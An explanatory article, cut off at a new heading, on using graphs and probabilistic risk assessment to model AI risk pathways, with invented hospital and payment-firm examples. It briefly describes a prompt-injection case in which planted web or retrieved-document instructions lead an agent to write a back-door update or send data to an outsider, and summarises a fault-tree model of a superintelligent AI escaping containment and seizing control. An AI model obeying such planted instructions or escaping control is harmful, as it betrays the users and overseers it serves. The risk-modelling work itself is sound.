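# Network and Graph Analysis of AI Risk Pathways

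## What a risk pathway graph is and what it is for

A risk pathway is a chain of causes that leads from a property of an AI system, or from the way people use it, to a harm. A pathway graph joins several of these chains into one diagram, where each shared step appears only once. Safety engineers have long drawn similar diagrams for nuclear power plants to identify which sequences of events could damage the reactor core and where a safeguard would help most. AI risk researchers have started to borrow the practice to find steps that many harms depend on, find loops through which a problem can make itself worse, and trace how one failure sets off others.

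An invented hospital gives a small example. It uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to write updates for its patient-records system, and a human reviewer has to approve each update. One night the agent writes a faulty update, the reviewer approves it without reading it closely, and the records system goes down. Written as a chain:

*faulty update → harmful update passes review → records system goes down*

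Many accounts of AI risk have this shape. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls it a risk scenario, a sequence of causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm. The shape is useful because a doubter can point to the exact arrow they doubt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace chains that end in human extinction, and they ask for a separate argument for every arrow because evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. For example, a test in which the hospital's agent writes bad code is evidence about the agent but not about the reviewer.

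A second chain starts when an outsider plants instructions in a web page that the agent will read. The agent follows them and writes an update with a back door, a concealed way into the system. The reviewer lets this update through as well, and the outsider copies the patient records.

*planted instructions → back-door update → harmful update passes review → patient records copied*

Joining the chains at their shared step gives a graph of six boxes and five arrows. Unlike either chain alone, the graph shows that review lies between every source of risk and every harm, so both risks would fall with a more careful reviewer and rise with a tired one.

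Joining the two stories also creates routes that nobody argued for. The stories described two routes from a source to a harm, but the graph contains four, because both chains now run through one box. One new route runs from the faulty update to the copied records, and the other runs from the planted instructions to the outage. Both are believable, since a careless update can open a security hole and an intruder may want the system down. An analyst still has to defend the new routes or split the shared box in two.

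### The vocabulary

In graph theory, the boxes are called nodes, and a graph whose links are arrows is a directed graph. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses the standard notation G = (V, E, W). V is the set of nodes, E is the set of arrows, each an ordered pair of nodes, and W assigns each arrow a positive weight. The hospital graph has six nodes and five arrows, and the arrows have no weights yet. A path is a route from node to node that follows the arrows. In a graph, a risk pathway is a path from a source of risk to a harm.

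A feedback loop is a path that returns to where it began. Suppose quick approvals please the hospital's managers, so they give the agent more work. The reviewer then has less time for each update, reads less and approves even faster. This loop is reinforcing because it amplifies a change. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when each outage leads the managers to hire another reviewer. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones. For example, the records system goes down, the pharmacy can no longer see prescriptions, and the wards then start to cancel treatments.

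Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide widely enough to disable a whole system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares definitions from complexity science, nuclear safety and finance, which emphasise harm to large parts of a system, harm that may be irreversible, and effects that spread in ways nobody can fully predict. Failures can also coincide without spreading. For example, a thousand hospitals that use the same agent could all lose their records on the same night if it made the same mistake in each of them. The paper therefore treats the adoption of a single model across critical infrastructure as one level at which systemic risk can arise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) locates systemic risk in how AI systems interact with one another and with markets and institutions, even when each system works as designed.

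### Four kinds of graph that look alike

Arrows mean different things in different directed graphs, even though the graphs look much the same on paper. This affects what a reader may conclude from a path.

| Kind of graph | Meaning of an arrow | Example from the hospital | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event graph | One event makes another possible or more likely | Harmful update passes review → records system goes down | By which routes can this harm come about, and which steps do they share? |
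| Influence graph | A rise in one quantity raises or lowers another | Updates per week → minutes of review per update (lowers) | Will a small change grow or die away? |
| Dependency graph | One organisation, service or model relies on another | Hospital → software firm → model provider | Who is exposed if this supplier fails? |
| Message graph | One agent sends messages to another | Coding agent → testing agent | Whom can a false statement reach, and in how many steps? |

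Diagrams of AI risk often mix events with quantities. An event either happens or doesn't, so we can ask how probable it is. For a quantity that rises and falls, such as review time, we ask how strongly it responds to other quantities. An arrow from "reviewer fatigue" to "harmful update passes review" starts at a quantity and ends at an event, so it has no definite meaning until someone decides how tired a reviewer must be for the fatigue to count.

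Loops also cause confusion. They are the main reason to draw an influence graph, but in an event graph a loop would mean that an event causes itself. That makes sense only if the analyst treats repeated events as separate, such as this week's approval and next week's. System-Theoretic Process Analysis is an engineering method built around loops, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes it among the techniques that analysts could apply to AI. The analyst models a system as nested control loops, each with a controller and feedback, and looks for control actions that are unsafe even though no component has broken.

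In a dependency graph, an arrow runs, for example, from a hospital to a supplier it relies on, so a failure travels against the arrows. The failure may also stop on the way, since a hospital that keeps paper copies can carry on for a while. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) studies this for software vulnerabilities by simulating 260 interconnected computer systems over 70 time steps. Its main analytical result is that isolating systems from one another can move the network below the threshold for a cascade. Whether a failure spreads therefore depends partly on how strong the connections are.

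A message graph records which agents can receive messages from which others, but not whether they believe or act on them. *Small-world Networks* also shows how much the right treatment of a graph depends on its purpose. In that paper, agents represent stakeholders and pass ideas about AI risks along the arrows. The procedure keeps only the statistically significant arrows and then removes every cycle, which leaves an order in which the agents can speak. Removing cycles is reasonable for a brainstorm, but in a study of how agents confirm one another's errors, it would remove the feedback loops being studied.

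### A tree of catastrophe and a slow accumulation

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents ASI-PATH, an early detailed model of AI risk in the form of an event graph. The model was designed to map how an AI far more intelligent than humans could seize control and cause a global disaster. Its core is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the outcome and branches downward into causes. The branches are joined by logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

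At the top of ASI-PATH, catastrophe requires that an AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity AND that its actions are unsafe. One layer down stand six conditions, and all six must hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- people build a "seed" AI capable of it
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
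- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

If the model is right, blocking any one of the six prevents this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum therefore attached interventions to the tree using influence diagrams, which add nodes for decisions. The interventions include setting up review boards for risky research and confining the AI.

ASI-PATH includes no probabilities, because many of its parameters were judged too uncertain to quantify without much more research. A fault tree also has no loops. Recursive self-improvement is a loop, in which an AI builds a better AI that then builds a better one still, but the upper layers of ASI-PATH represent it as a condition that either holds or does not.

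A tree with one top event suits a sudden disaster, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that an existential catastrophe could also develop gradually. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over the years until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh takes the stages of this process from systems analysis: a disturbance starts, spreads through a network, grows through cascades and feedback, and pushes the system past a critical threshold.

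Kasirzadeh applies these stages to the economy, politics and the military, and describes loops within and between them. In one loop, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. A thought experiment set in 2040 combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights into a "perfect storm". Kasirzadeh does not compute a model of any of this or measure the strength of the loops, and leaves the values of the critical thresholds outside the paper's scope. The argument is a good reason to look for connections among risks that researchers usually study separately, but it cannot show that the connections are strong enough to bring down a civilisation.

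### Pathways in a probabilistic framework

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to general-purpose AI, using a method centred on risk pathways.

Assessors begin with the aspects of a system, which the framework divides into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (such as access to the internet or to a company's databases) and impact domains, the areas of life where harm occurs. A pathway runs from a capability, a field of knowledge or an affordance to an impact domain. In one of the paper's examples, the pathway starts from the ability of an AI system to take in outside documents, which it looks up before it answers. An attacker adds a document that contains instructions, and the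 system stores it. Later, a routine query retrieves the document, and the agent follows the instructions and sends sensitive data to an outsider, breaching confidentiality. Assessors build pathways forward, from a capability to its possible consequences, and backward, from a harm to whatever could enable it. Working in both directions lets them check for pathways they have missed.

They then estimate likelihood step by step. The paper gives a simplified formula:

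P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". The same procedure works for the hospital's outage. Suppose the chance of a seriously faulty update within a year is 0.2, the chance that such an update passes review is 0.1, and the chance that an update that has passed brings the system down is 0.25. The product is 0.005, or 1 in 200.

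Wisakanto and colleagues regard that much precision as false for unprecedented events, so assessors work with bands. Nine likelihood levels run from LL-8, for odds between 1:1 and 1:10, down to LL-0, for odds beyond 1 in 10¹². Six severity levels run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level between 0 and 9. Assessors must record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. This record may be more useful than the numbers, which Wisakanto and colleagues concede may not be perfectly reproducible.

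Two optional tools deal with connections. With the Aspect Interaction Matrix, assessors go through pairs of aspects and consider whether each pair opens a new pathway, amplifies an existing one or changes its character. Some dangers need three aspects at once. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would. Going through every triple soon becomes impractical (20 aspects make 190 pairs but 1,140 triples), so for combinations of three or more the paper recommends a catalogue of known and imagined threats.

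The other tool is a list of "propagation operators", named mechanisms by which a risk spreads or changes as it moves through society. In one worked example, an AI system makes skewed medical diagnoses. Small harms add up as more patients pass through the system (accrual), and the bias appears at many healthcare providers at once because they adopt similar models (correlation). Medical practice then adapts to the systems (entrainment), and the result is a public health problem. The operators are meant to help assessors imagine how a risk could develop, and they do not come with equations. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that assessors will usually estimate the effect of societal steps through structured expert judgment.

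Both tools lengthen the list of scenarios. Assessors log each interaction they find as a further scenario with its own two levels, and the workbook scores each scenario separately. This can leave related entries inconsistent. Suppose the hospital's agent has a 0.02 probability of writing a back-door update within the year, the update has the same 0.1 probability of passing review, and the�theft then has a 0.5 probability of following. The risk of theft through the back door is 0.001, or one in 1,000. If the reviewer becomes overworked and passes 40 percent of harmful updates instead of 10, both risks quadruple, to one in 50 and one in 250. An assessor who revises only one of the two entries leaves the other wrong.

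The summary adds to the problem. When several scenarios fall under the same group of aspects, the report card shows the highest risk level among them, so that milder scenarios do not lower the group's rating. A group with ten pathways through one weak reviewer can therefore receive the same level as a group with one such pathway. A separate matrix counts the scenarios at each level but does not show which steps they share.

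### From separate pathways to a network

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts the term "risk pathway modeling" and presents flowcharts for six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, these are AI with general capabilities, the displacement of human labour, and the loss of human autonomy. The flowcharts are easy to read and help in deciding where to place safeguards, either upstream, where developers can still limit a capability, or downstream, where society can limit the damage.

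The scheme works least well for the risks that least resemble chains. Chin classes four of the six risks as linear and the other two, gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict, as non-linear, meaning that feedback, cascades and unforeseen interactions drive them. For geopolitical conflict, the entry under "event" is that any event could be the trigger. Chin acknowledges that the paper gives only one scenario for each risk, assigns no probabilities, and analyses the six risks separately although they are interconnected in reality. The paper's example of a connection is an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime carrying out an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. None of the six flowcharts contains this path, which runs through at least two of them.

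Wisakanto and colleagues had already identified the same gap. In discussing future research, they observe that current methods often analyse harm pathways individually, which limits what anyone can learn about how risks combine and amplify. They propose network models as a remedy. Knowledge graphs of threats, already used in cybersecurity, could uncover hidden connections. Hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes, could represent dangers that arise only from several causes together. They see Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to the nodes of a graph without loops, as especially promising for overlapping pathways. They also hope that network models will help identify critical vulnerabilities and represent feedback loops. A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so achieving all of this would require more than one kind of graph.

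The paper proposes all of this but contains no network model of AI risk. It therefore reports no critical vulnerabilities found with such a model and no comparison with the pathway-by-pathway method. The workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and illustrative case studies were only planned.

More recent work has not closed the gap by itself. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) links six clusters of failure in teams of people and AI systems and discusses how one can set off another, but the links form only a conceptual diagram. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise decline to estimate a probability of extinction, but they do state the condition that a network model would have to meet. Blocking one essential step lowers the risk of its pathway, but a claim about overall risk requires examining the alternative routes and the weaknesses that the routes share.

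## Building the graph and finding evidence for its arrows

An analyst needs all the pathways in one graph to look for alternative routes and shared weaknesses. Two careful analysts can draw very different graphs of the same risk, because they may disagree about the facts or make different choices about what to include and what an arrow means. A small invented example shows these choices.

### The example

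Suppose most payment firms in a country use the same AI model to approve card transactions, and the model's developer is rushing to release its next version. A ministry worries that a flaw in the new version could leave people unable to pay by card for days. It can afford only one of three measures: funding longer testing before the release, helping some of the firms move to a different model, or training staff to approve payments by hand.

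Everything here is invented, including the thresholds in the right-hand column. The graph has eight nodes:

| Letter | Node | When the node counts as present |
|---|---|---|
| R | Pressure to release quickly | The developer sets an earlier release date than its engineers asked for |
| T | Testing cut short | The developer skips at least a quarter of the planned tests |
| D | Undetected flaw in a widely used model | The released version has a serious flaw that nobody has noticed |
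| M | Reliance of many firms on that model | At least half of the payment firms use the model for most transactions |
| F | Simultaneous failure at those firms | The model stops working properly at most of those firms on the same day |
| S | Loss of staff able to work without it | Most of those firms have too few trained people to approve payments by hand |
| H | Prolonged loss of an essential service | Card payments stop for three days or more |
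| G | Regulatory scrutiny | A regulator opens an inquiry into the developer's releases |

It has eleven arrows:

- R→T: a developer in a hurry skips tests.
- T→D: fewer tests catch fewer flaws.
- D→F: the flaw sets off the failure.
- R→M: an early release gives the developer a lead over its rivals, and more firms adopt its model.
- M→F: the more firms use the model, the more of them fail together.
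- M→S: firms that rely on the model stop training people to do the work.
- S→M: firms without trained people rely on the model more.
- S→H: nobody can take over when the model fails.
- F→H: payments stop.
- F→G: the failure attracts the regulator's attention.
- G→R (negative): a developer under scrutiny gives its engineers more time.

D's name refers to wide use, but only M measures it. If D also required wide use, the graph would count the same fact twice.

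### Choosing what goes in

The analyst starts with the decision, because it determines which nodes have to be separate. The ministry's three measures act on T, M and S. If the analyst merged M and S into a single node called "dependence on AI", the ministry could no longer compare the effect of moving firms to another model with the effect of training their staff. A different decision, such as who should compensate the shops, would need other nodes, perhaps for insurers and contracts.

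The next step is to decide what the graph leaves out. The example omits investors because the ministry cannot do much about them, though they may be the reason the developer is in a hurry. It also omits power cuts, which can stop card payments too, so it covers only losses of service that begin with the model. Omitting a node is dangerous when it affects two others. For example, a recession could make the developer hurry and make the payment firms dismiss staff. R and S would then rise together, and an analyst who had left out the recession would overestimate how much the hurry contributes to the loss of staff.

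Lists of known risks help at this stage. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued risk sources for general-purpose AI, from training data and evaluation to cybersecurity and effects on society. They designed the catalogue as a checklist and warn that it is not exhaustive. They also point out that a safeguard can be a source of risk. For example, the ministry might move some firms to a model that turns out to be worse.

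The direction of the search matters too. Like Wisakanto and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend working both forward and backward. From their review of techniques in other safety-critical industries, they suggest scenario analysis for working forward and the fishbone method, which involves repeatedly asking why a harm might occur, for working backward. Asking "why?" about H soon leads through F and D to T and R, but it can easily miss G, which holds the pressure down and so does not look like a cause of anything bad. An analyst who starts at F and asks what else a failure would cause will probably think of the regulator.

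The level of detail is harder to settle, because nodes have no natural size. The analyst could split M into one node per firm or merge T and D into "poorly tested model". In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 published causal loop diagrams, which are influence graphs drawn to show feedback. The diagrams averaged 25 nodes and 37 arrows, but ranged from 5 to 140 nodes. When the researchers asked language models to reconstruct the diagrams, they told the models how many nodes to use, because a text allows many valid levels of abstraction.

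More detail also means more work, because a graph with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1) places where an arrow could go, counting both directions. That is 56 for the example, 600 for a graph of 25 nodes and 19,460 for one of 140. A reasonable rule is to split a node only when a measure would affect its parts differently or when the evidence about them differs.

Finally, the analyst has to choose a time span. Within a week, a flaw can bring down the firms and stop payments, but the number of trained staff hardly changes, so a graph for that week could treat S as fixed and drop M→S and S→M. Over five years, those two arrows may matter more than any others. If the nodes are events, the analyst also has to date them, so that no event causes itself. In a dated version of the example, M→S and G→R run from one year to the next, because firms take time to lose their trained staff and an inquiry takes time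 to change a developer's habits. The remaining nine arrows act within a year and form no loop.

### One meaning for every arrow

In the example, a positive arrow from X to Y means that if X rose while Y's other direct causes stayed the same, Y would be higher or more likely than if X had not risen. A negative arrow means Y would be lower or less likely.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which nodes are in the graph. The graph has no arrow from R to D because hurry produces undetected flaws only through skipped tests. If the analyst deleted T, the graph would need an arrow from R to D. The definition also rules out arrows that only show that one thing came before another, that two things tend to occur together, or that one is part of the other. A flaw in the model is not a reason to draw an arrow between D and M.

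People often misread an arrow's sign. A positive arrow means that the two nodes change in the same direction, whether they increase or decrease. R→T is positive, so less pressure to release leads to less skipping of tests. "Positive" also does not mean good, since G→R is the only negative arrow in the example and the only one the ministry would welcome.

That sign is open to dispute. A developer that expects new rules might hurry to release its model before they take effect, in which case scrutiny would increase the pressure. Scrutiny could also have both effects, increasing the pressure in the months before a rule and reducing it in the years after. An analyst who suspects this should split G into two nodes, such as "rules announced" and "inquiry under way", each with its own arrow, because a single weak arrow between G and R would describe neither effect. The example keeps one negative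 arrow because G stands for an inquiry that follows a failure.

### Causes that act only together

A flaw in a model that hardly anyone uses cannot stop many firms at once, and neither can wide use of a model that works. F therefore needs both D and M, an AND condition like those in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Drawn with ordinary arrows, one from D to F and another from M to F, it looks the same as an OR condition, but the two rules disagree in half of the possible situations:

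| Flaw (D) | Reliance (M) | F under AND | F under OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Weights on the arrows do not help if each arrow contributes separately. Suppose that F = *a*D + *b*M, where *a* and *b* are the weights, 1 means yes and 0 means no. F must be 0 when there is a flaw but no reliance, so *a* = 0. It must also be 0 when there is reliance but no flaw, so *b* = 0. But then F is 0 even when both are present, and it should be 1. The product F = D × M gives the right answer in all four rows, as does the rule that F occurs when D + M is at least 2. Both rules depend on D and M together, so neither can be assigned to a single arrow.

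There are two common ways to put the pair into the graph. The analyst can add a logic gate, which is a node marked AND, with arrows from D and M into the gate and one arrow from the gate to F. The analyst can also use a hyperedge, which joins all three nodes at once. It is written ({D, M}, F), with a set of causes where an ordinary arrow such as (D, F) has only one. Software for ordinary graphs can store gates, but a gate makes each route through it one step longer, which can change any measure that counts steps.

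Similarly, a prolonged loss at H needs F AND S, because firms that still have trained staff can approve payments by hand and keep the outage short. At M, either an early release or a loss of staff could increase reliance without the other. The example therefore uses AND at F and H, and OR at M, except where noted in a calculation.

These conditions change how to read a path. Three paths lead from R to H without visiting a node twice:

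- R→T→D→F→H
- R→M→F→H
- R→M→S→H

None of these paths fully describes a disaster. On the third, for example, the firms come to rely on the model and lose their trained staff, but nothing has failed yet. A path shows how an influence travels, and under AND conditions the harm may need several paths at once. The conditions also affect the ministry's choice. If H needs both F and S, enough trained staff would prevent a prolonged loss even if every firm failed. But F could still cause H despite the same training programme if either were sufficient.

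Standard definitions already allow for such cases. Gipiškis and colleagues follow an international standard in defining a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". Their definition of a risk management measure has the same provision, since some safeguards work only alongside others. Anyone who intends to calculate with a graph has to specify whether each source or measure acts alone or in combination, though a list can leave this open.

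### Asking experts

For many arrows, no measurements exist, so analysts ask people who know the field. Koessler and Schuett describe three techniques that bear on arrows.

In causal mapping, participants draw the causes and consequences of an issue and how they interact. An engineer at an AI developer might contribute R→T and a manager at a payment firm might contribute M→S, although neither knows the other's part of the graph. The result is a set of arrows, usually without numbers.

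The Delphi technique collects judgments, mostly forecasts, over several rounds. Participants answer separately, see a summary of what the others said and why, and may then revise their answers. The answers are anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The technique produces numbers, but it produces arrows for the graph only if the organisers ask about them.

In cross-impact analysis, each expert estimates how likely an event is and then how that estimate would change if another event had occurred. For example, an expert might give F a 2 percent chance of happening in a year, and raise that to 15 percent on learning that the model has a serious flaw. Other methods, including DEMATEL, also start from experts' judgments about pairs of events or factors.

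Pairwise questions can miss an AND condition. D and M can occur in four combinations, and F can have a different probability in each. An expert who gives the overall chance of F, the chance given D and the chance given M has supplied three numbers for four unknowns. The organisers also need to ask about D and M together, so they have to suspect the combination in advance.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, recommend causal mapping and only encourage cross-impact analysis. All three had been used in work on AI by 2023. Among the earlier work they list, Cremer and Whittlestone used causal mapping to look for warning signs of transformative AI, Losi used it to find feedback loops in AI regulation, and Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis to generate scenarios of the future of AI. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic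 AI risks, because these risks involve interacting technical, economic and political factors.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, which collected many expert judgments but no arrows. It was a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a world that continues as before and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of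 the economy are, and how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with the risk. They then chose the three risks that concerned them most.

In the scenario where the world continues as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures do not show the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about joint probabilities and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. If 18 risks each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10 percent if they always struck together, but 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, if they were independent.

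They also did not ask how one risk would change another. They list this among the study's limitations, noting that some of the risks overlap or interact, as disinformation and distrust of institutions do, but that the taxonomy required separate labels for them. Covering every interaction would have added 552 questions, one for each ordered pair of risks, to a survey that was already long. A more practical design would have asked each expert to name the few strongest influences on the risks they knew best.

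The written comments are the most promising material for a graph. Some experts said that race pressures and first-mover advantages make the most severe risks hard to prevent. One described the centralisation of power as self-reinforcing, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. An analyst could turn such remarks into candidate arrows, but the number of experts who mention an arrow would be a poor measure of agreement, since nobody asked the others about it. The panel was also not a random sample. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and 79 percent of the participants came from Europe or North America.

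### Using incidents and records of dependence

Incident collections can show that the effect an arrow represents has occurred at least once. If a developer skipped tests, missed a flaw and caused an outage, that incident is evidence for T→D→F. However, it is difficult to reconstruct that chain from a news report.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a collection of AI risk reports from news archives and two existing incident databases. They filtered hundreds of millions of articles by keyword, then used a language model to pick out reports of AI risk and extract the main facts, recording each event's cause, process and result in separate fields. Of the reports that remained, 264,776 described a specific event. A second program compared pairs of reports and grouped those about the same event, which produced 54,386 groups.

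The cause and result fields could suggest arrows, but they contain free text, so someone has to decide whether "rushed rollout" in one report and "inadequate checks" in another both refer to T. Zhang and colleagues' causal tags do not solve this. A tag records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. A payment failure might be correctly tagged "AI system, unintentional, after deployment" without any mention of the skipped tests.

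Zhang and colleagues measured the errors at each stage. When their method labelled a report as describing a specific event, it was right 90 percent of the time, but it missed 24 percent of the reports that did describe one. Grouping reports by incident was harder. In a test with 351 known incidents, the method produced 476 groups, so some incidents appeared more than once. This happened because a report could join a group only if it matched every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, under which A, B and C belong together if A matches B and B matches C, more than 260,000 reports ended up in a single group.

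Split incidents are a particular problem for studying simultaneous failures. If one flawed model stopped forty payment firms and local newspapers each covered only their local firm, the collection might contain forty separate incidents, and an analyst could mistake one common cause for forty independent failures. Counting reports instead of incidents would create a different distortion by giving more weight to groups with more reports. The largest group contains 151 reports, while 16,197 groups contain only one.

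The more basic limitation is that an incident collection contains only things that went wrong. To estimate the strength of T→D, an analyst also needs the releases that went well. Suppose developers cut testing short in 30 of 40 recorded failures. If they also cut testing short in three quarters of all releases, failures were no more likely after shortened testing than after full testing. News archives rarely contain the figure for all releases, but developers' own release records might.

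Records of dependence, such as contracts, invoices and software inventories, can establish directly how many firms use a model, so M needs no expert opinion. But they do not establish that those firms would fail together, because some may have a second model ready or run an older version without the flaw. The records therefore support the existence of M→F but do not show how strong it is.

### Extracting arrows from text with language models

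A language model can turn a long document into a list of arrows in seconds. Several groups have tested whether these lists are correct.

In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models on system dynamics, a method that represents feedback between quantities. They invented nouns and wrote sentences of the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are" to test whether the models could read causal relationships from a text without relying on knowledge from training. Of the 24 tests, four contained a single arrow, 14 a single loop, and six several overlapping loops. A model passed a test only if it found every arrow, gave each the right direction and sign, and added no others.

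Two models, GPT-4.5-preview and o1, passed all 24 tests, while GPT-4o-mini passed one. Together, the 11 models passed 141 of 264 attempts, or 53 percent, according to the published results for each model, though the paper's text gives an average of 49.6 percent. Of the 123 failures, 60 involved only wrong signs, 17 only invented arrows, and two only missing arrows. The other 44 involved several kinds of error. GPT-4o found every arrow in every test but still failed 14 times, each time because it marked a positive arrow as negative when the sentence described a decrease. Given "the less pressure, the fewer skipped tests", it would probably have got the sign of R→T wrong.

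Schoenberg and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow instructions. They asked for diagrams explaining the American Revolution and road rage, with requirements such as "at least 8 feedback loops". The models passed two thirds of these 18 tests on average, and in 40 of the 66 failures the only fault was too few loops. This tendency is a drawback for anyone who wants to find loops. The researchers had also seen it while developing the software, when models produced long causal chains that never fed back into the rest of the system.

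The models have improved since. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran newer models through 53 tests in the same software framework. Each of the eight commercial models in the final ranking passed between 75 and 89 percent overall, and at least 21 of the 24 translation tests. Signs in plainly worded text are therefore much less of a problem than in early 2025. But on three tests of more complex causal reasoning, no model passed more than two, and several of the strongest passed none, though three tests are too few to rank the models. When a test set a maximum number of elements, commercial models still added extra links in 33 percent of cases. Leitch also asked models to add to an existing diagram from a written passage while keeping every old arrow. GPT-5.1 did this in all eight tests and o4-mini in one. An analyst who repeatedly updates a graph with an unsuitable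 model could lose arrows without noticing.

Real documents are much harder because they rarely state causes in standard sentences and they spread the evidence for one arrow over many pages. Saklad and colleagues tested whether models could reconstruct the 292 published diagrams from the text of the papers, after removing explicit descriptions of the diagrams. The texts averaged about 40,000 characters. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5, had an arrow precision of 0.85, so most of the arrows it proposed had support in the published diagram or the text. Its arrow recall was only 0.31, so it missed most of the arrows in the published diagrams. No other model did noticeably better on recall, and scores stayed low even when the models did not have to identify the nodes.

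Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because authors can draw an arrow that their text never explains, and about 12 percent of the nodes in the diagrams did not appear in the text at all. But if nodes were missing independently of one another, roughly 77 percent of arrows would still have both ends in the text, far more than the models found. Copying errors do not explain the shortfall, since a second person who relabelled 37 of the diagrams found nearly the same arrows as the first. A published diagram is its authors' opinion about the world, so these scores measure agreement with the authors and cannot show whether the models or the authors are right.

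Missing arrows damage a loop more than a list, because losing any one arrow breaks the loop. The loop R→T→D→F→G→R has five arrows. If a model found each with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, it would recover the whole loop about once in 400 attempts. This figure is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and the recall score gives partial credit. Still, it suggests that a model with high precision and low recall can propose arrows for people to check, but that an arrow's absence from its list is weak evidence that the influence does not exist.

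Someone also has to check the arrows against the source, because a model can fill in familiar relationships from its training data. Schoenberg and colleagues used invented words for this reason. If the ministry asks a model to extract arrows from a report on payment firms, the model may add "regulation slows innovation" even if that claim isn't in the report. Such additions are easier to catch if the model also returns the sentence behind each arrow and somebody looks those sentences up.

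### Tracing a number back to its source

Numbers need the same check before an analyst uses them as arrow strengths. For example, the Delphi study lists a figure of 16.6 percent beside competitive dynamics, a risk in which a race among developers increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An analyst who wants a strength for R→T might write 0.166 beside the arrow without checking the figure.

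Neither the wording nor the figure supports that. The wording comes from the definition that Saeri and colleagues showed to their participants, so it is a premise of the question, not the experts' conclusion. The figure is the average probability that the experts gave to catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030, if organisations and governments continue as before. It covers every route from a race to a catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, the same experts put the probability at about 7 percent. The strength of R→T is how much more likely a developer is to skip tests when it is in a hurry, which nobody in the study estimated.

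In RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues labelled 19.78 percent of the incidents as showing a lack of capability or robustness. This figure also can't be used for D→F, because it doesn't measure how often a flawed model brings down the firms that use it. It is a share of reported incidents, and it would rise if newspapers covered fewer deepfakes.

Two sources may also agree because they have a common origin. Saeri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both sort risks with a taxonomy developed at MIT, so their similar categories don't confirm that the categories are right. Experts read about the same incidents that incident collections record, and language models learn from what those experts write. An arrow supported by a Delphi panel, a news archive and a language model could still depend on one widely read article.

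A usable record for an arrow is short. For M→S in the example, it might read: "Positive. Three of five managers interviewed in March had stopped training staff to approve payments by hand. No estimate of strength. Applies to large firms." The record should also state what any number measures. A thick arrow can mean that the influence is strong, that it is likely, or that the analyst feels sure about it, and a calculation that mixes the three is meaningless.

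Omitted arrows need records as well. The example has 11 of 56 possible arrows, so it also makes 45 claims that one node has no direct influence on another. One of these claims, that a prolonged loss of card payments does not itself increase regulatory scrutiny, is almost certainly false. The example leaves out this arrow, H→G, because the failure has already brought in the regulator by then. An analyst who recorded this reason would at least know which arrow to add back if the results depended on it.

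## Finding the nodes on which many pathways depend

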